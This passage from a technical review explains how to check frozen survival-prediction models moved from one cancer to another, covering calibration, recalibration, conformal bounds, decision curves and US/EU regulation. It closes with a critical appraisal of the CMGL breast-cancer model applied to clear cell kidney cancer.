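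If a frozen score measures cell division, it should fall when a drug stops cells dividing. Ramaker and colleagues looked for such a response in a public database of gene activity in drug-treated cancer cells. Oestradiol, a hormone that makes some breast cancer cells divide, ranked in the top 20% of drugs for its association with their index, and two drugs that slow growth ranked in the bottom 10%. A similar result for a transferred score would show that it responds to cell division, but experiments on cultured cells cannot show whether that is why it predicts patients' survival.

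## Checking predicted probabilities before they guide decisions

A patient who is deciding whether to accept a toxic drug needs to know how high the risk is, as well as whether it is higher than other people's. A frozen model can rank patients well and still get this wrong. Many survival models turn a score into a probability with

S(t|x) = S₀(t)^exp(score),

where S₀(t) is the baseline survival, the probability that a patient with a score of zero survives past time t. The score depends on the patient's inputs, but S₀ comes from the patients who supplied the training data. Suppose three-year baseline survival is 0.90 in breast cancer and 0.70 in kidney cancer, and the score has the same effect on the hazard in both.

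| Hazard relative to baseline | Three-year survival predicted by the frozen breast cancer model | True three-year survival in kidney cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 95% | 84% |
| Same | 90% | 70% |
| Twice | 81% | 49% |
| Four times | 66% | 24% |

The patients are in the same order in both columns, so the C-index is unaffected. But for a patient with twice the baseline hazard, the model predicts an 81% chance of surviving three years, when the true figure is 49%.

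Some models cannot produce a probability. Royston and Altman (2013), in *External validation of a Cox prognostic model*, point out that researchers who publish a Cox model almost never report its baseline survival (S₀), because the usual fitting procedure does not estimate it. Such a model's score can be used to rank kidney cancer patients, but calculating each patient's risk also requires S₀.

### Measuring calibration

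Calibration-in-the-large compares the average predicted risk with the proportion of patients who had the event. Researchers often report it as the ratio of observed to expected events, which should be 1. The calibration slope measures whether the predictions are spread out by the right amount. For survival models, *Tutorial on survival modeling with applications to omics data* gives the equation

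ln(−ln S_observed) = α + β × ln(−ln S_predicted),

where good calibration means an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. In the table, β is 1 and α is 1.22 in every row, because the cumulative hazard in kidney cancer is e^1.22, or about 3.4, times what the model assumes. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. If β were 0.5, patients whose predicted hazard was four times the baseline would really have only twice the baseline hazard. This is a likely problem after a change of disease, since some features that mattered in the source disease may have little effect in the target.

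Researchers need to check both the calibration slope and whether the total number of events matches the number predicted. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of breast cancer recurrence, developed in Dutch patients, on 686 German patients. The slope was 1.10, close to the ideal of 1, but recurrence within five years was 27% more common than predicted. Their second example, a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, predicted almost exactly the right number of deaths (ratio 1.01), but its slope was only 0.72.

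A calibration curve plots observed against predicted risk over the whole range. Many researchers instead plot the averages of ten groups of patients, which can hide errors. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, while the model overestimated risk mainly above that level. Riley and colleagues add that this error might not matter much, because doctors would probably treat high-risk and very high-risk patients the same way.

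Censoring complicates these comparisons, because nobody knows whether a patient who left the study early was alive at the chosen time. One solution is to give each patient i a pseudo-value,

n × S(t) − (n − 1) × S₋ᵢ(t),

where S is the Kaplan–Meier estimate for all n patients and S₋ᵢ is the estimate without patient i. Take the six kidney cancer patients from the first worked example. Survival at year 4 was 0.444 with everyone included and is 0.40 without patient 3, who moved away at year 3. Patient 3's pseudo-value is therefore 6 × 0.444 − 5 × 0.40 = 0.67, or two-thirds of a survivor. Patient 1, who died at year 1, gets 0. Researchers can then draw a smooth curve through the pseudo-values. Like the Kaplan–Meier curve, this method assumes that patients who leave have the same outlook as those who stay.

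### Wrong probabilities without a change of disease

Calibration is often poor even in the cancer a model was trained on. Ghawami audited neural networks that predict survival, most of which combine slides with gene activity, on held-out TCGA patients with the same cancer as the training patients. One experiment trained three networks on breast cancer, and the other used existing results for 11 network designs in five cancers. Each pairing of network and cancer had five test subsets, which gave 290 tests of whether predicted and observed survival agreed at the median time of death.

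After correction for multiple testing, 166 of the 290 calibration tests showed significant miscalibration. The network that ranked patients best, a glioma model with a C-index of 0.817, failed the test in all five subsets. For cancer of the womb lining, only five of 55 tests showed miscalibration, but with about 15 deaths per subset, the tests could easily have missed it.

Ghawami acknowledges an important limitation of the larger experiment, which is that its networks supplied only risk scores, so the survival curves had to be reconstructed with the formula at the start of this section. The reconstruction assumes that the hazard ratio between patients stays constant over time, and some of the miscalibration may come from that assumption rather than from the networks. It also treats each score as the logarithm of a hazard, which it may not be. The breast cancer experiment was meant to avoid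 the problem, and 12 of its 15 tests rejected calibration. However, Ghawami's methods describe a direct conversion to survival curves for only one of the three networks, SurvPath, which failed four of its five tests.

In simulations with so few deaths, the tests also rejected 17% to 21% of perfectly calibrated models instead of 5%. That would explain at most about 58 of the 166 rejections, so miscalibration still seems widespread, though its size is unclear. Riley and colleagues advise against this type of test because its p-value depends on how researchers group the patients and shows neither the size nor the direction of the error.

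A change of hospital can make the probabilities much worse. Xing and colleagues ran frozen TCGA models on patients with the same cancers from other collections and calculated the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.25. Averaged over follow-up and over the four cohorts, the eight existing slide models scored between 0.63 and 0.91. In clear cell kidney cancer, one of them had a C-index of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.90, which is possible only if its predictions were confident and wrong for most patients. The way the researchers converted the networks' output into probabilities may partly explain such large errors. Even Xing and colleagues' own method, which ranked patients best, had a Brier score of 0.30, still worse than 0.25.

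### Lower bounds on survival time

A model can give each patient a time that they have a 90% chance of outliving, instead of a probability. To set this bound with conformal methods, researchers first use the model to estimate the time by which 10% of similar patients will have died. They then measure how far these estimates overshoot the survival times of a separate calibration group, whose outcomes are known, and lower every new patient's bound by enough to make about 90% of the bounds correct.

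The method works only if new patients resemble the calibration group, and in a frozen transfer they don't. For example, 90% of breast cancer patients might survive past a given time, but only 70% of kidney cancer patients, as in the second row of the table above.

In *A Multi-Cohort Validation of Censoring-Aware Conformal Lower Predictive Bounds*, Hong (2026) trained slide models on TCGA and applied them to patients with the same cancers in CPTAC to test the effect of changing only the hospitals. Hong tested the bounds both after recalibrating them on local patients and with the TCGA adjustment unchanged. The study also compared a simple method, which treats the end of follow-up as death, with one that accounts for censoring. The table gives the typical bound in days.

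| Cancer | Simple method, recalibrated | Simple method, not recalibrated | Censoring-aware, recalibrated | Censoring-aware, not recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cell kidney | 41 | 101 | 322 | 330 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma | 40 | 6 | 120 | 54 |
| Womb lining | 184 | 77 | 275 | 226 |

Without recalibration, an estimated 96% or more of patients outlived their lower bound on survival time in all three cancers. This high coverage is not enough to show that the transfer worked, because a bound can be correct but too short to be useful. In lung cancer, for example, the simple method's bound fell from 40 days to 6. The kidney cancer bounds did not shrink, so transfer does not always cause this problem. The result for cancer of the womb lining is only illustrative, because that cohort had ten deaths.

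Coverage can also be good on average but poor in particular groups. In an exploratory analysis of five TCGA cancers, Hong adjusted the bounds separately for patients at low, medium and high predicted risk. Estimated coverage was below 90% in all 15 groups and only 25% to 38% among low-risk patients. These figures are rough because the groups were small, with fewer than one death on average in the smallest. They suggest that the bounds may be least reliable for the patients who receive the most reassuring ones.

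### Recalibration, the smallest departure from a frozen transfer

Recalibration keeps each patient's score and changes only the probability assigned to it. In the simplest version, researchers count the deaths in the target cohort and divide by the number the frozen model predicts over the time each patient was observed. If 100 kidney cancer patients died and the breast cancer model predicted 29.5 deaths, the ratio is 3.4. Multiplying every patient's cumulative hazard by 3.4 lowers an incorrect survival prediction of 81% to 49%. If the timing of deaths also differs between the two diseases, researchers need to estimate a new baseline curve.

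*Development and External Validation of a Home-based Risk Prediction Model* applied the same correction to real data. It used a second cohort to test a model that predicts when natural menopause begins. The C statistic was 0.888 and the slope 1.026, but the model predicted only 82% of the number of events that occurred. The researchers therefore lowered ten-year baseline survival (here, the chance of not yet having reached menopause) from 0.470 to 0.321. For a woman with twice the baseline hazard, this change raises the predicted chance of menopause within ten years from 78% to 90%.

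Recalibration requires outcomes from patients with the target disease, and a hospital often has too few. The uncertainty in the ratio depends mainly on the number of deaths. With 100 deaths, the 95% confidence interval for the patient's corrected survival runs from about 42% to 56%. With 20 deaths and the same ratio, it runs from about 33% to 63%.

Estimating a slope as well as an intercept can correct predictions that are too extreme. Ghawami applied Platt scaling, which estimates both, to the three breast cancer networks. Without correction for multiple testing, the networks failed 6 of 15 tests after rescaling, down from 14, and the ranking of patients did not change. With isotonic regression, a more flexible method, they still failed 12, probably because about 360 patients were too few to fit it. Ghawami fitted and tested the rescaling at a single time point, so it may not work at others.

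If the frozen score ranks one patient above another who is really at higher risk, recalibration leaves them in the wrong order. (A negative slope would reverse the ranking, but that amounts to flipping the score after seeing the outcomes.) Royston and Altman therefore consider poor discrimination a more serious failing than poor calibration. An uninformative score can become well calibrated, because recalibration shrinks its slope to about zero and gives every patient the average risk. Probabilities that are correct overall can still be wrong for men, for women or for one stage of disease, so researchers should check these groups separately.

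### Decision curves

A model with imperfect probabilities may still improve decisions, and one with good probabilities may not. Net benefit weighs the patients a model correctly selects for treatment against those it selects unnecessarily:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × p/(1 − p)) / n,

where p is the risk at which a doctor would treat. A threshold of 20% implies that treating four patients who would have survived anyway is an acceptable price for treating one who would have died, so each false positive counts as 0.2/0.8, or a quarter.

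In the invented cohort of 320 kidney cancer patients, the model put 120 in the high-risk group and 200 in the low-risk group. Three-year survival was 67% in the high-risk group (about 40 deaths) and 85% in the low-risk group (about 30 deaths).

- Treating everyone gives (70 − 250/4)/320 = 0.02.
- Treating only the high-risk group gives (40 − 80/4)/320 = 0.06.
- Treating nobody gives 0.

Using the risk groups to decide treatment gives the highest net benefit at this threshold. Its net benefit of 0.06 is equivalent to finding 20 of the patients who would have died and treating nobody unnecessarily. If the hospital instead uses the model's uncorrected probabilities, with the baseline error from the first table, the predicted risk is about 11% in the high-risk group and 5% in the low-risk group. Nobody reaches the 20% threshold, so nobody is treated and the net benefit is 0. Recalibration raises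 the net benefit to 0.06 without changing how the model ranks patients.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, which researchers should agree on with doctors and patients beforehand. If the corrected risks are 33% and 15%, sorting patients into the two groups can change decisions only at thresholds between 15% and 33%. At lower thresholds the doctor would treat everyone, and at higher ones nobody. At thresholds below 38%, Riley and colleagues' breast cancer model was no better than treating everyone.

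The decision curve should also include the simple clinical model the hospital could use instead. Net benefit counts every treated patient who would have died without treatment as a success, so using it assumes that the treatment works in the patients the model selects.

### Steps before clinical use

The first step is to write down the model's intended use in the target disease, because this determines which patients, time horizon and risk threshold the tests should use. For example, the model might estimate the risk of death within three years for adults who have had surgery for clear cell kidney cancer that has not spread, to help a specialist decide how often to scan them. "Predicts survival in kidney cancer" is too vague to settle these choices.

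Next, the hospital can run the model on new patients and record its predictions without showing them to doctors. Within weeks, this shows whether the inputs arrive in time, how often they are missing and how many patients cross the threshold. Checking calibration takes much longer. About 22% of the invented cohort died within three years, so the hospital would need about 460 patients to observe 100 deaths. With 100 new patients a year, it would take more than four and a half years to enrol them and another three to follow them up. Several hospitals would probably have to share the work.

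The software should also detect unfamiliar inputs, such as a damaged slide or a laboratory value in the wrong unit. It should flag patients who look unlike the kidney cancer patients in whom researchers validated the model. The usual comparison is with the training data, but a breast cancer model's training data contain no kidney tumours, so the detector might flag everyone. Neither comparison can detect that a familiar-looking patient has a different outlook because treatment has changed.

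Riley and colleagues warn that improvements in care can make a model's probabilities inaccurate, which is a reason to keep monitoring outcomes after the model goes into use. If a new drug halved the death rate, a patient who previously had a 49% chance of surviving three years would have a 70% chance. Monitoring becomes harder once doctors act on the predictions. If they treat high-risk patients more intensively and the treatment works, fewer will die than predicted, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. Hospitals should therefore record who received extra treatment because of the score, and decide in advance how large an error would lead them to recalibrate the model or stop using it.

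### US and EU rules on a new disease

US regulation depends heavily on a product's intended use. The federal rule reproduced in MedDeviceGuide's *21 CFR 807 Subpart E* requires a company to submit a new premarket notification when it makes a major change to the intended use of a device already on the market. Extending a breast cancer test to kidney cancer would very probably count as such a change. US law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for another condition, but this permission is not evidence that the device works for that condition.

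Companies can agree some later changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance, under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), such a plan may cover updates for a particular site, which could include local recalibration. The changes must stay within the intended use and generally within the approved indications, although the guidance leaves some room for certain changes to the indications, according to FDA Law Blog (2025). A plan might therefore cover recalibrating an authorised kidney cancer model at a new hospital, but it is unlikely to cover adapting a breast cancer model for kidney cancer.

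Some software that supports doctors' decisions does not count as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation of rules the agency revised in January, sets out four conditions for this exemption, including that the software must not analyse medical images. A model that analyses pathology slides would therefore probably not qualify. In one of the presentation's examples, the agency does not intend to actively regulate a tool that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant from clinical characteristics and published evidence. It would regulate the same tool if it used images, genomic data or other information that is not "well-understood and accepted for the stated clinical use". A gene score with good evidence in breast cancer but none in kidney cancer would fit that description if it were used for kidney cancer.

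There is less official advice on how much clinical evidence such software needs. The law firm Sheppard Mullin reports in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) that the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026. A draft guidance from January 2025 covers AI devices more broadly, and Ghawami cites its discussion of calibration. An FDA agenda lists the final version among the agency's second-tier priorities.

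AI medical devices and diagnostic tests remain high-risk under the European Union's AI Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The obligations that come with this status do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amendment postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The trade association Leaseurope (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products.

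Until then, the main requirements come from the EU's existing regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests, under which the evidence a manufacturer must provide depends on the product's stated purpose. Under Article 16 of both regulations, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a product already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. A company that bought a breast cancer model and sold it for kidney cancer would itself have to supply the evidence for kidney cancer.

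## Worked appraisal of a breast cancer model applied to kidney cancer

CMGL sorts breast tumours into five subtypes using gene activity, microRNAs, DNA methylation and gene copy number. Fan and colleagues trained it on TCGA data from 671 patients with breast cancer. They then applied it, without retraining, to 314 patients with clear cell kidney cancer, and the resulting groups differed greatly in survival. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but their article does not establish whether training on breast cancer contributed to it.

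### How CMGL turns a tumour into 64 numbers

In the first stage, a separate network for each type of data gives each breast cancer subtype j an amount of evidence eⱼ, which is zero or more. The model converts the evidence into probabilities and a measure of uncertainty:

αⱼ = eⱼ + 1, S = sum of all five αⱼ, probability of subtype j = αⱼ/S, uncertainty = 5/S.

If a tumour's gene activity provides 15 units of evidence for Basal-like and none for the other subtypes, S is 20, the probability of Basal-like is 80% and the uncertainty is 0.25. With no evidence, each subtype gets 20% and the uncertainty is 1. Another network uses these results to give each type of data a confidence weight for that patient. The four weights always add up to 1, so they can show that methylation is less reliable than gene activity, but they can't all fall when a tumour is unfamiliar in every respect, as a kidney tumour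 might be.

In the second stage, the model combines the four types of data according to their weights. It links two patients only if they are close neighbours in all four, and mixes each patient's information with that of linked patients. The result is 64 numbers per patient (an embedding), from which the final layer predicts the subtype. In cross-validation, CMGL classified 85.7% of breast tumours correctly, compared with 83.6% for the best of four competing models.

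Fan and colleagues kept the 64 numbers for the kidney cancer patients and grouped the patients into three clusters with k-means. This method places a chosen number of centres among the patients and moves them until each centre is the average of the patients nearest to it.

| Cluster | Patients | Breast subtype it resembled | Typical active genes | Five-year disease-specific survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
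| Low risk | 206 | Luminal A (98.1%) | Cell junctions, metabolism | 83.8% |
| Intermediate risk | 28 | Not given in the main text | Collagen, cell skeleton | Not given in the main text |
| High risk | 80 | Basal-like (88.8%) | Cell division | 47.0% |

The hazard ratio for the high-risk cluster compared with the low-risk one was 3.99 for death from the cancer (95% confidence interval 2.39 to 6.65) and 2.74 for progression.

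### Did the model receive the right inputs?

The study's greatest strength is that CMGL was trained only on subtype labels, without survival data, so it cannot have overfitted to survival. Kidney survival influenced only the number of clusters, but that is enough that the results need confirming in other patients. The main text does not mention a protocol written in advance.

It is less certain that each column held the same gene in both diseases. The feature counts match the "Top" version of MLOmics, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether they selected its genes once for all cancers or separately for each task. Each dataset had about 18,000 genes before selection, so two lists of 5,000 drawn at random would share only about 1,400.

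The results are weak evidence that the columns were in the right order. The fast-dividing kidney tumours resembled the Basal-like subtype, which also divides quickly. A model with scrambled columns could still have separated the patients, but it would have matched them to that subtype only by chance. However, Luminal B tumours also divide quickly, so chance alone would often produce a plausible match. The data files are public and name the gene in each row, so anyone can settle the question by comparing the two gene lists.

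Yang and colleagues also standardised the "Top" features. If they did this separately for each cancer, a kidney patient's inputs depend partly on the other patients in the kidney cohort.

The article does not explain how the model linked kidney patients to one another or to breast cancer patients. This may matter little, because two patients are linked only if they are neighbours in all four types of data. Suppose the model linked kidney patients only to one another and used each patient's 23 nearest neighbours, the largest number that Fan and colleagues tried. If the four types of data were unrelated, the average patient would have 313 × (23/313)⁴ = 0.009 links. The four types are related, so there would be more links, but we do not know how many. If there were many, mixing information between linked patients could make the clusters look more distinct than the tumours are.

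It is also slightly unclear how many inputs the model's confidence network takes. Fan and colleagues describe three in an April 2026 preprint and four in the published article. The breast cancer results in the two versions match to four decimal places, so probably only the description changed. Anyone repeating the transfer should check the number of inputs in the released code.

The study did well to keep survival data out of training, but it has not shown that the kidney data entered the model correctly.

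### Could hospitals or patient selection explain the result?

Both cohorts come from TCGA, and some centres may have supplied both breast and kidney tumours. A hospital signature is a less likely explanation here than for a model trained on survival, because it would have to be related to subtype among the breast cancer patients and to survival among the kidney cancer patients to create the gap. Researchers could check for this by comparing patients only with others from the same hospital.

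Patient selection is harder to dismiss, because the main text does not compare the 314 patients with the other 223 in the TCGA cohort. If the excluded patients had smaller or earlier tumours, for example, the result might not apply to them.

We also cannot tell how much performance CMGL lost between breast cancer and kidney cancer. Fan and colleagues related the breast cancer subtypes to survival, but the main text gives no figures for this, and they did not test the model on breast cancer patients from outside TCGA. Confounding by hospital seems unlikely to explain the whole result, but nobody has ruled it out.

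### Is the survival difference real?

The log-rank test across the three clusters gave p = 3.66 × 10⁻⁸ for death from the cancer. Fan and colleagues chose the number of clusters partly by this p-value, so it needs correcting for the six combinations tested (three cluster counts, each with two endpoints). Multiplying by six gives 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, and even this correction is stricter than necessary because the six tests overlap. The researchers would have had to try more than 1.3 million independent combinations before the corrected value reached 0.05, so selection alone does not explain the result.

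The hazard ratio of 4 between the groups of 80 and 206 patients is a large effect, but the equivalent C-index of about 0.66 is a less impressive result for ranking patients by risk. Judging from the width of the confidence interval, about 60 patients in the two groups died of the cancer, which is enough to show a clear difference but not to measure it precisely.

Some of the other figures are less reliable. The median time to progression was 1,111 days in the high-risk cluster and 3,766 days, or more than ten years, in the low-risk cluster. The low-risk figure depends on very few people because the cohort's follow-up was short. The intermediate cluster is also too small to place with confidence. If its true five-year survival were 65%, an estimate from 28 patients could easily be off by 18 percentage points in either direction, even with complete follow-up.

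### Did training on breast cancer produce the difference?

The most serious rival explanation is that almost any grouping based on gene activity separates these patients. Shimoni tested random gene sets, and 82% of them did so.

The choice of genes in a set made little difference. The share of sets that succeeded in both halves of the cohort was barely above the 50% expected if success in one half were unrelated to success in the other, and the excess could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18).

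However, Shimoni counted every set that passed a threshold of roughly p = 0.05, while the comparison between CMGL's high-risk and low-risk clusters gave p = 4.18 × 10⁻⁹. CMGL may therefore do better than most random gene sets, but we cannot tell from these figures because Shimoni divided patients at the median, and k-means can pick out a smaller, more extreme group. If a median split put CMGL's 80 high-risk patients in the same half as 77 patients at ordinary risk, the hazard ratio would fall from 4 to about 2.5, even though the model had identified the same high-risk patients.

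A fair comparison would use the same 15,200 inputs and the same clustering method for each alternative. Fan and colleagues plotted the raw kidney data next to the embeddings, so they could also have clustered the raw data and compared survival between the clusters. The main text reports neither this test nor a comparison with an untrained version of the network.

They could also use models they already have. Their breast cancer comparisons used five splits of the data and three random starting points, which gives up to 15 trained models, but they report kidney results for only one. Running the others on the kidney data would show how much the result depends on the training run. They also trained CMGL on glioblastoma, lower-grade glioma and ovarian cancer, with the same number of inputs. If those models separated kidney patients equally well, the separation would not depend on anything specific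 to breast cancer. Testing an untrained network would then show whether training on any cancer had helped.

The main text reports no second kidney cohort to test whether survival also differs between the groups in new patients. With a quarter of patients in the high-risk group, researchers would need only about 22 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 4, or about 87 if the true ratio were 2. They would have to keep the three cluster centres fixed and run the same test on the random gene sets.

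CMGL's groups clearly differ in survival in this cohort, but without these comparisons we cannot attribute the difference to what the model learned from breast cancer.

### Do the groups add to stage, grade and age?

The main text reports no adjustment for stage, grade or age. This is the most important omission for a doctor, because doctors already know all three for most patients.

A rough calculation shows how much stage might explain. If advanced tumours have R times the death rate of early ones, and CMGL's groups tell us nothing beyond stage, the hazard ratio between the groups would be

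[1 + a(R − 1)] / [1 + b(R − 1)],

where a and b are the shares of patients with advanced tumours in the high-risk and low-risk groups. Suppose R is 8, and 75% of the high-risk group but only 25% of the low-risk group have advanced tumours. Stage alone would then produce a hazard ratio of 2.3, leaving about 1.8 of the observed 3.99 for everything else. To explain the full 3.99, the shares would have to be about 90% and 12%. So stage could account for much of the difference, but it would have to be very unevenly distributed to account for all of it. Grade and age could explain part of the remainder.

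Fan and colleagues have not tested whether group membership adds prognostic value beyond age, stage and grade. They could add these factors to their Cox model without collecting new data, because TCGA records grade for nearly all of these patients, but the cohort may be too small to settle the question. If the factors explained half of the variation in group membership, an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.8 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.9 to 3.7, which includes 1 (no effect).

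### Do the groups make biological sense?

The high-risk tumours almost certainly divide faster. Genes for the mitotic spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart during cell division, were strongly over-represented among the cluster's distinctive genes (adjusted p = 7.0 × 10⁻⁷). Even if an unsuitable background list had made this p-value 180 times too small, as in the worked enrichment example, the correct value would be about 0.0001.

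The same pattern appears whichever number of clusters the researchers use.

| Number of clusters | Patients in the fast-dividing cluster | Adjusted p-value for spindle genes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.0000007 |
| 4 | 76 | 0.000007 |

This shows that the fast-dividing group does not depend on choosing three clusters. The rows are not independent confirmation, because each comes from dividing the same patients using the same 64 numbers. Splitting patients by random genes can also produce cell-division enrichment, so the finding does not show that training on breast cancer was necessary.

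The descriptions of the other two clusters are less certain. Fan and colleagues call the low-risk cluster "epithelial and metabolic". The evidence for cell junctions is good (adjusted p = 0.0015), but the leading metabolic pathway was not significant with three clusters (0.17), although it was with two (0.0013). Some of the cluster's typical genes, such as CLDN10 and FBP1, are also active in healthy kidney, so these samples may simply contain more normal tissue. Collagen genes in the intermediate cluster could mean that those samples contain more stroma and fewer cancer cells. Comparing tumour purity between the clusters would help test both possibilities.

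Fan and colleagues also argue that the clusters match ccA and ccB, two subtypes of clear cell kidney cancer that Brannon and colleagues described in 2010 based on gene activity. Patients with ccA tumours tend to live longer, and their tumours have more active genes for fat metabolism. Genes for cell division are more active in ccB tumours, as are genes typical of mesenchymal cells, which are more mobile than the epithelial cells lining the kidney's tubules.

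The resemblance is plausible, but three clusters cannot match two subtypes one to one. The low-risk cluster might correspond to ccA, and the other two, with 108 patients between them, might both be ccB. The main text compares biological themes but not individual patients. Researchers could classify each patient as ccA or ccB using the published gene lists and count how many fall in the expected cluster.

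Close agreement would support the biological interpretation but weaken the case for using CMGL, because a hospital could then classify tumours with the existing kidney cancer genes, without a breast cancer model or three other types of molecular data. The groups are biologically coherent, but that is little evidence of the transfer's value.

### Are there any probabilities to check?

CMGL predicts the probability that a tumour belongs to each breast cancer subtype, not the probability that a patient will die, so there is no calibration to test. A hospital could assign each group its five-year death rate in this cohort, 53% for high-risk patients and 16% for low-risk ones. But these rates come from the same patients whose survival helped determine the number of groups, so they would need checking in another cohort.

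The supplement or the released code may contain answers to some of the remaining questions, especially those about the patient links, but the article does not describe any supplementary table as covering adjustment for stage and grade, a random or untrained baseline, or a second kidney cohort.

| Claim | Evidence given | Evidence missing | Analysis that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breast cancer model ran correctly on kidney tumours | Frozen parameters and equal numbers of features | Whether the genes and their order match, and how the model linked kidney patients | Compare the gene lists in the public files and check the transfer code |
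| The groups differ in survival | Hazard ratio 3.99, p = 3.66 × 10⁻⁸ | Confirmation in other patients | Apply fixed cluster centres to a second kidney cohort |
| Breast cancer training produced the difference | High-risk tumours resemble the Basal-like subtype | A random or untrained baseline | Repeat the analysis with random genes, untrained networks and the raw data |
| The groups add to what doctors already know | None in the main text | Adjustment for age, stage and grade | Compare Cox models with and without the groups |
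| The groups match ccA and ccB | Similar active genes | Agreement patient by patient | Classify each tumour as ccA or ccB and compare with its cluster |
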